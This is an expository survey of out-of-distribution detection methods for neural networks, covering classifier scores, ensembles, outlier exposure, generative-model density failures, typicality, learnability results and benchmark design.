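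Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is somewhat too strong. A more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, and other layers may contain information that the last layer has lost. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019), Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues trained a detector on each layer and found that an early layer always worked best. They suggest that later layers specialise in separating the classes. They needed some out-of-distribution images to find the best layer, although for a CIFAR-10 network the best layer was the same with all four out-of-distribution datasets they tried.

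Lee and colleagues also detected foreign images much better when they used more than the last layer. With a CIFAR-10 network and house numbers as the foreign images, FPR@95 was 68% for maximum softmax probability and 45% for the Mahalanobis distance in the last layer. It fell to 4% when they combined all the layers and slightly altered each image to raise its score. But Abdelzad and colleagues point out that this version uses samples of the foreign dataset to learn how much weight to give each layer, so its detector is fitted to one kind of foreign input.

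It is still unclear how much information classifiers lose. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) describes one line of research that constrains training to preserve that information. It also describes contrary evidence that a linear probe detects unfamiliar inputs better in layers where each class has shrunk to a tighter cluster.

Even when the features contain the information needed to detect foreign inputs, a detector has to use the right parts of them. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 main directions of variation, using the foreign images to choose the directions and how many to keep. This raised the Mahalanobis AUC by more than ten percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others. The best directions therefore depend on P_other, the unknown distribution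 of the foreign inputs.

Adding a distance score to a logit score does not solve this either. Li and colleagues found that the sum helped with textures for some networks but had no consistent advantage on other datasets.

### Disagreement between networks

Another way to flag unfamiliar inputs is to train several networks and check whether they agree. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends about five. The networks train on the same data, but each starts from different random weights and processes the data in a different order. The ensemble then averages their predictions. The hope is that the networks agree on inputs like the training data and disagree on others.

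A Bayesian neural network uses a similar idea. It starts with a probability distribution over possible weights, called the prior, and updates it with the training data to get the posterior. It then averages its predictions over the posterior. Calculating the posterior exactly is infeasible for ordinary networks, so researchers approximate it.

An average prediction can be uncertain because each network is unsure or because each is sure of something different. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and it allows the two causes to be separated:

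H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

The first term on the right is called aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Here is an invented example with two networks and two classes:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Total | Average of each | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged digit | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Foreign image | 99%, 1% | 1%, 99% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

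The maximum softmax probability of the average is 50% in both rows. Disagreement flags only the foreign image, so it avoids one of the problems with logit scores, which make familiar but ambiguous inputs look foreign.

However, this is still disagreement about labels. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, describe a thought experiment with only two possible hypotheses, g and h, whose predictions differ for every input. A few training examples are enough to show that g is right, which leaves no uncertainty about any input, even one unlike anything in the training data. They also argue that there is a trade-off between generalisation and detecting unfamiliar inputs, because prior knowledge that lets a network extend its predictions beyond the training data can make it less uncertain there.

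Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to large datasets. With unlimited training data, the posterior shrinks to a single set of weights and the disagreement disappears. If disagreement were the right measure, no input would then be OOD. They trained a Bayesian last layer on features from an ImageNet network to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of a single ordinary network.

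Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found the opposite trend. They trained Bayesian networks on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 MNIST digits and used Fashion-MNIST images of clothes as the unfamiliar inputs. The AUC of the disagreement score rose with training set size, from 0.82 to 0.84 to 0.94. An ordinary network scored by entropy did worse at every size, with AUCs of 0.52, 0.68 and 0.79.

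The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues kept the features fixed, so more data could only reduce the disagreement. Raina and Schmah trained the whole network, and its accuracy on digits rose from 93% to 98%, so it was probably also learning better features. Five thousand digits is also a small training set, and the argument that disagreement disappears applies to very large ones.

A second experiment by Raina and Schmah fits the objection better. They started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and continued training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With textures as the foreign images, disagreement among 500 networks drawn from the posterior had an AUC of 0.56, while the entropy of an ordinary network had 0.96. The best score was the largest logit after averaging the 500 networks' logits, with an AUC of 0.98.

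### Training with sample outliers

If a classifier does not learn what foreign inputs look like, one remedy is to show it some. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced this as "outlier exposure" in 2018. The network trains on familiar images as usual and also on a collection of outliers, for which it should spread its confidence evenly over all classes. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, write the quantity to minimise as

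average of L(f(x), y) over familiar inputs + λ × average of H(f(x′), U) over outliers

L is the ordinary classification loss, f(x) is the network's prediction and U gives every class the same probability. Here H is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the prediction equals U, and λ sets how much the outliers count. At test time, the detector can again use maximum softmax probability. The method assumes that the chosen outliers resemble the foreign inputs the network will later receive, or at least that what it learns from the outliers carries over to those inputs.

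Liu and colleagues do the same with energy. They penalise familiar images with energy above one threshold and outliers with energy below another, which pushes the two groups apart. The FPR@95 figures below are averages over six foreign datasets, from the results they published with their code, *energy ood* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

| Method | Trained with outliers? | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
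|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | no | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| Energy | no | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | no | 37.1% | 54.6% |
| Outlier exposure | yes | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Energy with outliers | yes | 3.3% | 47.6% |

The outliers helped a lot on CIFAR-10 but less on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance, which used no outliers, did slightly better than outlier exposure. Liu and colleagues took the outliers from a very large and varied collection of small web images, after removing images that were also in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. A collection this broad may well contain images similar to those in the test datasets.

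Li and colleagues object that a network trained with outlier exposure still has only its original classes, so its score still measures uncertainty about the label. They also argue that what the network learns from one set of outliers may not apply to others. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, it became better at detecting most out-of-distribution datasets but not MNIST digits, which look very different from the natural photographs they used as outliers.

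They also object that outlier exposure harms generalisation. They tested the same network on images of the same ten classes from other collections, and on CIFAR-10 images with added noise and other distortions. Outlier exposure reduced its accuracy by more than 10%. A network trained to be uncertain about a wide range of unusual images also becomes less reliable on unusual images of things it should recognise, such as a blurred photograph of a dog.

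The loss of accuracy from outlier exposure may depend on how the network was trained. Li and colleagues also found lower accuracy on ordinary test images, while Diers and Pigorsch found a 3% error rate on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. Diers and Pigorsch started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which may have helped. They measured accuracy only on images from the same source as the training data, so their result doesn't show how much accuracy the network would lose under covariate shift.

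Diers and Pigorsch also tried leaving the classifier unchanged and training a second one on its softmax probabilities, with photographs of food as the outliers. The second classifier also detected other kinds of foreign images, and adding it cannot reduce the first network's accuracy. But it receives only the softmax probabilities, so it can't recover information that softmax discards. For example, it can't distinguish the logits (5, 1, 0) from (14, 10, 9), because both produce the same probabilities.

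### Adding an "other" class

A network with K classes can have an extra output for "none of these", as Thulasidasan and colleagues proposed in 2020. The score is the probability of that extra class, p_(K+1). Of all the methods here, this one comes closest to measuring whether an input falls outside the known classes, and Li and colleagues call it the most natural way to repair a classifier. It also depends the most on having the right training examples.

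Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". They then tested it on the remaining classes. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class, since these resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

The approach can work if the possible foreign inputs are few and known. Diers and Pigorsch mention medicine, where doctors understand the origin of some anomalies well enough to expect future cases to resemble past ones. For self-driving cars, however, Li and colleagues expect each unfamiliar scene to differ from earlier ones.

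### When foreign inputs are rare

AUC and FPR@95 do not depend on how common foreign inputs are, but the meaning of a flag does. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 40% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar inputs. This corresponds to an FPR@95 of 60%, slightly better than the averages for logit scores on ImageNet networks. Out of 10,000 inputs:

- 100 are OOD, and the detector flags 40 of them.
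- 9,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 495 of them.

P(OOD | flagged) = 40 / (40 + 495) ≈ 7%

More than nine in ten flags are therefore false alarms. The probability that an unflagged input is OOD is 60/9,465, or about 0.6%, compared with 1% before the test.

A much better detector would do little to change this at the same threshold. If it caught 97 of the 100 foreign inputs, about what the energy score achieved on CIFAR-10 after training with outliers, only 97 of its 592 flags, or 16%, would be correct, because the other 495 would be false alarms. If a detector caught 40% of the foreign inputs, it could wrongly flag only 40 of the 9,900 familiar ones, or 0.4%, for half its flags to be correct. Most detectors would catch fewer than 40% at a threshold that strict.

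Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that AUC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other. A published AUC or FPR@95 is therefore not enough to predict how useful a detector will be without an estimate of how often OOD inputs will occur, and that estimate is often a guess. If 10% of inputs were OOD, 47% of the first detector's flags would be correct.

It is at least possible to control the false alarms. As *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* explains, any of these scores becomes a hypothesis test when a detector ranks it against the scores of n familiar inputs that the network did not train on:

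p = (1 + number of those inputs that look at least as foreign) / (n + 1)

If the detector flags an input only when p is at most 0.01, it will wrongly flag at most 1% of new familiar inputs on average, provided that they come from the same source as the n inputs. This limit holds for any score, even a useless one, because it applies only to familiar inputs and doesn't guarantee how many foreign inputs the detector catches.

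### When the shift is known or the pretraining is broad

A defender of these methods can accept that the scores measure something other than whether an input is OOD and still find them useful, as long as the two correlate in the case at hand. That is more likely when people know what kind of OOD input to expect, or when a network has trained on such varied data that its features distinguish far more than its own classes.

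There is fairly good evidence that knowing what kind of foreign inputs to expect helps a classifier flag them. Detection using the Mahalanobis distance improved by ten points when Li and colleagues knew which foreign images to look for, and an "other" class worked on objects similar to its examples. In the same experiments, the advantage quickly disappeared when the foreign inputs were of a different kind.

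Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining helps. The largest network they tested, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, was trained on a very large collection of web images. The next table compares its FPR@95 with that of a small network trained only on ImageNet, using maximum softmax probability for both.

| Foreign images | ResNet-18 | ViT-G/14 DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes outside ImageNet's thousand | 83% | 56% |
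| Textures | 71% | 48% |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 74% | 45% |

This is a clear improvement, but the large network still accepts about half of the foreign images. Its features are better than these scores suggest, and much of its remaining difficulty is knowing which features matter. On the hardest of the three datasets, the classes outside ImageNet's thousand, the oracle's AUC was still more than five percentage points short of perfect, and the best practical detector did worse than the oracle.

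Broad pretraining also helps less when unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied classifiers that each cover a single domain, such as images of tissue or rocks. Using the Mahalanobis distance on the features of a more broadly trained "teacher" network, it reported an average FPR@95 of 1.1% for images from other domains and 81.2% for new classes from the same domain. A tissue classifier with this detector would almost always flag a photograph of a car but usually miss a new type of tissue, which is probably the more important case in a hospital.

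Some of the benefit of pretraining also comes from training on the OOD test images themselves. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found a sudden jump in OOD detection for some that had pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection from which ImageNet's usual thousand classes were later drawn. The test images also came from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on them, even though the images were OOD relative to the thousand classes the networks finally learned to label.

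## Can any method be guaranteed to flag unfamiliar inputs?

No method can flag every kind of unfamiliar input, but guarantees are possible when the unfamiliar inputs meet certain conditions.

The detectors in the previous section relied on classifiers. A generative model instead estimates how probable the inputs themselves are. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed flagging any input to which such a model assigns a low probability. For images, this probability is usually a density, meaning probability per unit of volume in the space of possible images.

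### House numbers under a model of CIFAR-10

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this proposal with Glow, a normalizing flow. This type of generative model turns images into simple random noise by reversible steps and can calculate the density of any image exactly. The results below are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a higher density for images of the same size.

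| Images | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same source | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Foreign images | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

Both models assigned higher densities to the unfamiliar images than to their own training images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of about 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The typical house-number image therefore has a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of the typical CIFAR-10 test image, and a detector that flags low densities does worse than guessing. A membership test based on density alone would also fail, because it would classify the house-number images as training images.

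Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem in two other kinds of generative model, one of which predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts tokens. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and the model did not rank the two datasets correctly at any point in training. Images of a single flat colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The effect does not occur in reverse, as a Glow model trained on house numbers does not assign higher density to CIFAR-10.

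Their explanation is that the house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them. Suppose a model has learned a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Data with mean 0 and variance v then has an average log-density of −0.919 − v/2 under the model. This is −1.42 for data from the training distribution, which has variance 1, and −1.04 for foreign data with variance 0.25. The foreign data scores higher because it is closer to the peak on average.

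Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a restricted version of Glow, using a rough approximation. When they made images greyer, which reduces their variance, the density went up as predicted. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, add that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, and much of this is not specific to the training images.

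### The most probable point can be atypical

Another explanation is that a source may almost never produce its most probable inputs. Take 1,000 independent numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a point at distance r from the origin, the density is

p(x) = (2π)^(−500) × e^(−r²/2)

The density is highest at the origin, where all the numbers are zero. But a sample's squared distance from the origin, r², is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so r is close to √1000, or about 31.6. Nearly all samples lie between 29.5 and 33.7 from the origin. The density there is lower by a factor of about e⁵⁰⁰, but the volume available at distance r grows in proportion to r⁹⁹⁹, which more than offsets the lower density.

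Typicality is an attempt to allow for this. Let H be the average of −ln p(x) over the source, called its entropy. A typicality test flags an input if

|−ln p(x) − H| > ε

for some chosen margin ε. In the example, H is about 1,419 and −ln p at the origin is about 919, so the test flags the origin even though no point has a higher density. House numbers might similarly lie in a region that has a high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution but is so small that the source almost never produces an image there.

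Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. One could measure the average of the 1,000 numbers instead of the distance from the origin. That average is nearly always within 0.1 of zero, so the origin is perfectly typical by this measure. The point where every number equals 1 is at exactly the typical distance from the origin, but its average is more than 30 standard deviations too high.

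Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, make a related objection with biased coins. If 100 coins each have a 75% chance of landing heads, typical outcomes have about 75 heads, and 100 heads is atypical. But 100 heads is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one such sequence in the typical set with 100 heads would keep the set the same size and make it slightly more probable. It is therefore unclear why 100 heads should count as unfamiliar when the sequence it replaced does not.

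### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a model with exactly the right densities can rank inputs misleadingly, because densities change with how we describe the inputs. In one dimension, if z = f(x) is a reversible change of description, then

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

For example, suppose a machine cuts squares whose sides are spread evenly between 0 and 10 cm. If the squares are measured by side, they all have the same probability density, 0.1 per cm. If they are measured by area, the density is 0.1/(2 × side) per cm², which is 0.05 for a side of 1 cm and 0.0056 for a side of 9 cm. A detector that flags the 5% of squares with the lowest density cannot single any out by side, but when the same squares are measured by area, it flags every one with a side above 9.5 cm.

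Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, data can always be represented so that the density is the same everywhere. In that representation, neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single out any input. Other representations can reverse the ranking of inputs by density. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example where a change of variables moves the anomalies out of the low-density region, so a search for low densities misses them. Pixel values are only one of many ways to represent an image, so a detector's output may depend partly on the file format.

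Zhang and colleagues reply that this applies only where the density is above zero. If the source could never produce a house number, a house number has zero density in every description, so a perfect model would always flag it.

Texts and other discrete items have probabilities instead of densities, and relabelling the items does not change their probabilities. But the probabilities still depend on how finely we divide the items. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the animals are dogs and the breeds are equally common within each species, each dog breed has a probability of 0.05% and each cat breed has a probability of 5%. A detector based on breed probability would rate every dog as 100 times less familiar than every cat, which would not help it flag a horse as unfamiliar.

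### A perfect model is not always the best detector

Let p(x) be the density of x under the training distribution, q(x) its density under the foreign one, and π the share of foreign inputs. By Bayes' rule,

P(OOD | x) = πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x))

For a given π, this depends only on the ratio q(x)/p(x), so a threshold on this ratio is the best possible test, as with the likelihood ratio for membership. The ratio also avoids the problem with coordinates, because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. But q is usually unknown.

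Li and colleagues show what can go wrong without q in an example with a single number. Familiar inputs come from a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign inputs from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is e^(2x − 2), so the best rule is to flag large values. A perfect model of the familiar inputs also flags very negative values, which are rare but almost never foreign. Moving the model's centre to the left makes it a worse description of the data and a better detector, as these AUCs show:

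| Centre of the model | Foreign inputs centred on 2 | Foreign inputs centred on −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −2 (wrong) | 0.921 | 0.145 |

The wrong model does almost as well as possible in the middle column and much worse than guessing in the last column. Nobody can tell whether the change is an improvement without knowing which unfamiliar inputs to expect.

The same thing happens with images. Li and colleagues fitted bell curves to an ImageNet network's features. As they gradually made the fit worse, detection of images from outside ImageNet's thousand classes steadily improved. Zhang and colleagues used a trained Glow model as the data source so that they knew the true densities exactly. They trained a second Glow model on 40,000 of its samples and used photographs of celebrities as the unfamiliar images. The true densities gave an AUC of 0.96, while the second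 model's less accurate densities gave 0.98.

### Repairs that stand in for the foreign distribution

Several repairs replace the unknown q with something available. Zhang and colleagues describe three versions:

- Ren and colleagues train a second model on perturbed copies of the training data.
- Schirrmeister and colleagues train one on a broad collection of images.
- Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor.

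All three compare the model's density for an input with that of the stand-in. The compressor fits this pattern because a program that needs L(x) bits to store an image in effect gives it a probability of 2^(−L(x)). The corrected score is

score(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

and a higher score means less familiar. Suppose, as an invented example, that the compressor needs 4.9 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image and 3.0 for a house number. With densities close to those that Nalisnick and colleagues measured, the scores are 3.5 − 4.9 = −1.4 and 2.4 − 3.0 = −0.6. The house number now counts as less familiar, because the correction removes the advantage it had from being simple.

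Membership tests use the zlib ratio and a reference model in a similar way, but in out-of-distribution detection the stand-in has to represent inputs that nobody has collected.

Each repair therefore assumes that foreign inputs resemble a particular kind of data, whether perturbed training data, images in general, or whatever the compressor stores efficiently. If the assumption is right, the ratio is the best possible test, but otherwise it may do badly. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that methods trained on perturbed inputs fail on some foreign datasets.

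A typicality test needs no stand-in, but it assumes that foreign inputs have unusually high or low densities. This assumption holds for the house numbers, which average 2.389 bits per dimension, far from the training images' 3.386. The test would miss foreign images with ordinary densities. Such images may be easy to make, since turning an image greyer raises its density, and one could stop when the density matches the training average.

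Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use the idea to detect harmful requests to language models. They turned 10,000 safe prompts into vectors of 1,024 numbers and found that these lie in a thin shell around their average, much like the samples in the 1,000-number example. Their detector learns only from safe prompts and compares each new prompt with its neighbours. When set to catch 95% of the texts in one collection of offensive language, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best existing safety filter they tested.

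The detector relies on harmful prompts being atypical. Ganguly and colleagues argue that they are atypical by design, because an attack has to depart from ordinary language. That is plausible for strange strings that trick a model, but less so for a harmful request in plain English. The offensive texts in that collection are also tweets, while the safe prompts are instructions to an assistant, so some of the detector's success may come from distinguishing tweets from instructions.

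### Is the model or the method at fault?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high density that Glow assigns to house numbers to an error in the model. They think it reasonable to assume that the CIFAR-10 source would never produce a house number. If so, the true density of a house number is zero and Glow's estimate is wrong.

This may seem hard to believe, since Glow produces images that look like CIFAR-10 and never seems to produce a house number. Zhang and colleagues show with a simple example that a very small error is enough. Suppose the source produces a million different images with equal probability, and there are 100 foreign images that it never produces. A model moves 0.01% of the total probability from the real images to the foreign ones:

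- each real image has a probability of 0.9999 in a million
- each foreign image has a probability of 0.0001/100, which is one in a million

A model can assign every foreign image a higher probability than any real one and still produce a foreign image only once in 10,000 tries. Its average log-likelihood on real images is then only 0.0001 nats below that of a perfect model, so ordinary training would hardly correct the error. This requires far fewer possible foreign images than real ones, which seems plausible when the foreign images are house numbers and the real ones are photographs of animals and vehicles, because house numbers have smoother textures.

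*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) suggests instead that the models may be good and that density is the wrong thing to measure, because its new test, based on typicality, succeeded where density had failed. Zhang and colleagues answer that such tests may succeed by correcting for the model's errors, since a suspiciously high density for an image is a sign of error.

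Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can settle whether the CIFAR-10 source could ever produce a house number. But they have some evidence that better models are possible. When they trained a pixel-by-pixel model to assign low probability to particular unfamiliar images, it could still assign high probability to the familiar ones. This training required examples of the unfamiliar images, so it still depends on knowing what to expect.

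### Every score has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for any score, there are foreign distributions on which it does no better than guessing, even if the score uses the true density of the familiar inputs. A score gives each input one number, and many inputs usually share the same number. A foreign distribution can make some of these inputs more common and others rarer without changing how often each score occurs. The scores of familiar and foreign inputs then have the same distribution, so the AUC is 0.5.

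For example, let familiar inputs be pairs of numbers (a, b), both drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on 0. To make a foreign input, draw such a pair and, if a and b have opposite signs, flip the sign of b. Half of all familiar pairs have opposite signs, but no foreign pair does. Flipping the sign doesn't change the pair's distance from the origin, so its density under the familiar distribution stays the same. Tests based on density or typicality therefore do no better than chance at telling the two sources apart.

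A score that used the signs would do better on this foreign source but would miss others. Claims that one score is better than another therefore make sense only for a stated range of foreign distributions. Perfect detection is also impossible if a foreign source sometimes produces inputs that the familiar source could produce too, since no rule can classify such an input correctly every time.

### When more training data is enough

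A guarantee may still be possible if we restrict which foreign distributions can occur. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends their 2022 study of which restrictions are enough. They start with a set of possible pairs, each with a familiar and a foreign distribution. A learning algorithm receives examples only from the familiar one and must choose a rule for flagging inputs. Detection is "learnable" if some algorithm's error approaches that of the best available rule as the number of examples grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the set.

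If the set includes every possible pair, detection is not learnable for any useful collection of rules. Overlap between the two distributions is one obstacle. In the example with bell curves centred on 0 and 2, the rule with the fewest errors flags values above 1 if half of all inputs are foreign, but only those above 3.3 if 1% are. Examples from the familiar distribution contain no information about that percentage, so the right threshold can't be determined from them, however many there are.

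Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection is unlearnable if the rules can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar and have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size normally have a finite one. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees that enough data will lead to a good rule, but this guarantee doesn't extend to OOD detection, because all the training examples are familiar inputs.

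Fang and colleagues also identify cases where detection is learnable:

- **Finitely many possible inputs.** If the distributions don't overlap, a large enough network can learn detection exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.
- **Finitely many familiar distributions.** For each one, there must be a single rule that is close to the best possible both for the familiar inputs and for every foreign distribution that might accompany it.
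- **No thinly covered regions.** Together, the familiar and foreign inputs must cover the whole space of inputs without leaving any part too sparse or too crowded. A rule that separates them perfectly must also be available. A region without training examples is then probably foreign.

The condition that there be finitely many possible inputs is of limited practical help. Digital images satisfy it, but the number of possible images the size of CIFAR-10's has about 7,400 digits. Fang and colleagues also show that, when there is only one familiar class, the available rules must include almost every possible way of dividing the inputs, which no practical network could offer.

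Their results are more encouraging for far OOD inputs, which are separated from familiar inputs by a gap. For these inputs, under mild further conditions, the error of the nearest-neighbour detector from the previous section approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows. The authors leave the question open for near OOD inputs, whose distribution may overlap with that of familiar inputs.

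### Weaker guarantees and the value of a gap

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study a weaker guarantee in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. The usual "uniform" guarantee fixes in advance a number of examples that is enough for every pair of distributions. A "non-uniform" learner also reaches the required accuracy eventually, but the number of examples it needs can depend on the distribution and may have no upper limit.

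In the next table, a region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so it has no holes or dents. A region is bounded if it fits within a known size.

| Assumption about the two distributions | Learnable eventually? | Can the number of examples be fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Their regions don't overlap | Not in general | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region is bounded |
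| No overlap, and one has a density that changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region is bounded |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not with two or more dimensions | No |
| No overlap, the familiar region is convex, and its distribution has a density | Yes | No, even if the region is bounded |

The result in the top row disproves a conjecture from Fang and colleagues' earlier work. No matter how many familiar examples an algorithm has, infinitely many pairs of distributions fit them, and these pairs differ in the space between the examples.

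A known gap between familiar and foreign inputs solves this problem. Garov and Chaudhuri use a cautious procedure that accepts an input only if no foreign distribution consistent with the examples could have produced it. If every foreign input is more than one unit from the familiar region, the procedure accepts everything within one unit of a training example and flags the rest, so it never accepts a foreign input. It wrongly flags many familiar inputs at first, but fewer as the examples fill the region.

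Covering the region with examples can take more data than anyone could collect. If familiar inputs are spread evenly through a 20-dimensional box whose sides are each ten times as long as the gap, covering most of it takes more than 10²¹ examples. Real images probably occupy a much thinner region, which may be part of why nearest-neighbour methods work in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri similarly suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and common benchmarks have convenient properties.

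Whether there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs also depends on how the detector represents them. In the network that Li and colleagues trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the features of cat and dog pictures overlapped, though another network might separate them well. A guarantee that assumes a gap would not apply to Li's network, and familiar examples alone cannot show whether there is a gap for an unfamiliar class that nobody has tested.

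These obstacles still affect research. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) discusses both the likelihood paradox and the impossibility theorems, and uses diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to characterise different kinds of shift. These models can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested one trained on ImageNet and found that it was fairly good at flagging photographs of plants and animals as unfamiliar but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on them.

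### One input or many

Zhang and colleagues' result about blind spots applies to a detector that must judge each input alone. A tester who has a batch of inputs from the same source can compare the whole batch with familiar data. In the example with pairs of numbers, a single pair with matching signs is not suspicious, because half of all familiar pairs have them. But the chance that the familiar source would produce 20 such pairs in a row is about one in a million.

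Standard statistical tests can detect any fixed difference between two distributions if both samples are large enough, even if nobody knows in advance what the difference is. A hospital could use such a test to detect that a new scanner's images differ from the old one's, even if no single image looks unusual. The test would be less useful for a self-driving car, which may have to react to the first unfamiliar scene it encounters.

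## How reliable are detectors in tests, from small classifiers to web-trained models?

The guarantees in the previous section depend on conditions that are hard to check for photographs or text, so researchers mostly judge detectors by testing them. A typical test treats one dataset as familiar and several others as foreign. Researchers train a network on part of the familiar dataset, use the detector to score the rest and the foreign datasets, and report an AUC or FPR@95 for each foreign dataset.

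Nobody has to label the images, because each image's dataset serves as its label. But the result depends heavily on which foreign datasets the researchers choose. Handwritten digits are easy to tell from colour photographs. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a harder, near-OOD test with dogs as familiar and wolves as foreign. The detector in *Beyond the Class Subspace* almost always flagged images from other domains but usually missed new classes within its own domain. An average over mostly distant datasets would hide this weakness.

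### Testing on a third dataset

Many detectors have a threshold or other settings that someone must choose, often with the help of sample foreign images. If the test then uses the same foreign dataset, the detector may only have learned to recognise that dataset. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets to prevent this:

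1. The detector learns from a familiar dataset, such as CIFAR-10.
2. A second dataset, such as MNIST, supplies foreign images for choosing the threshold and other settings.
3. The detector must tell new familiar images from those in a third dataset, which it has not trained on.

Each method was tested on 308 combinations of datasets. Half of the test images were out-of-distribution, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A network trained directly to separate the first dataset from the second did so almost perfectly. When the out-of-distribution images came from a third dataset instead, its average accuracy was 68%. Methods with more freedom to adapt to the second dataset generally lost more accuracy than simple ones, such as a threshold on the softmax probability.

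Accuracy also depended on the images. An autoencoder was nearly perfect when MNIST was the familiar dataset but did much worse when the familiar dataset was more complex. Most methods were much less accurate on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets have the same number and size of images and differ only in variety. On the larger images, the best method averaged less than 80% accuracy. The networks tested were small by today's standards, and Li and colleagues found that broad pretraining helps.

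### Familiar objects in foreign photographs

A dataset can also contain images that are not foreign at all. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, count an image as foreign to ImageNet only if it shows no object from ImageNet's thousand classes, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of the test sets that researchers commonly used:

| "Foreign" test set | Images showing an ImageNet object |
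|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard part | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images belong to a class that ImageNet has under another name, such as "hayfield" in Places, which ImageNet calls "hay". Others happen to show an object from an ImageNet class. For example, many pictures in the "striped" class of Textures show zebras, which may partly explain why Li and colleagues found ImageNet networks so confident about striped textures.

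Easy foreign datasets and tuning on the test's own outliers make detectors look better than they are, but hidden familiar objects make them look worse. Let c be the share of "foreign" images with a familiar object, a the share of those that the detector accepts, and f the share of truly foreign images that it accepts. The test then reports

measured FPR@95 = c × a + (1 − c) × f

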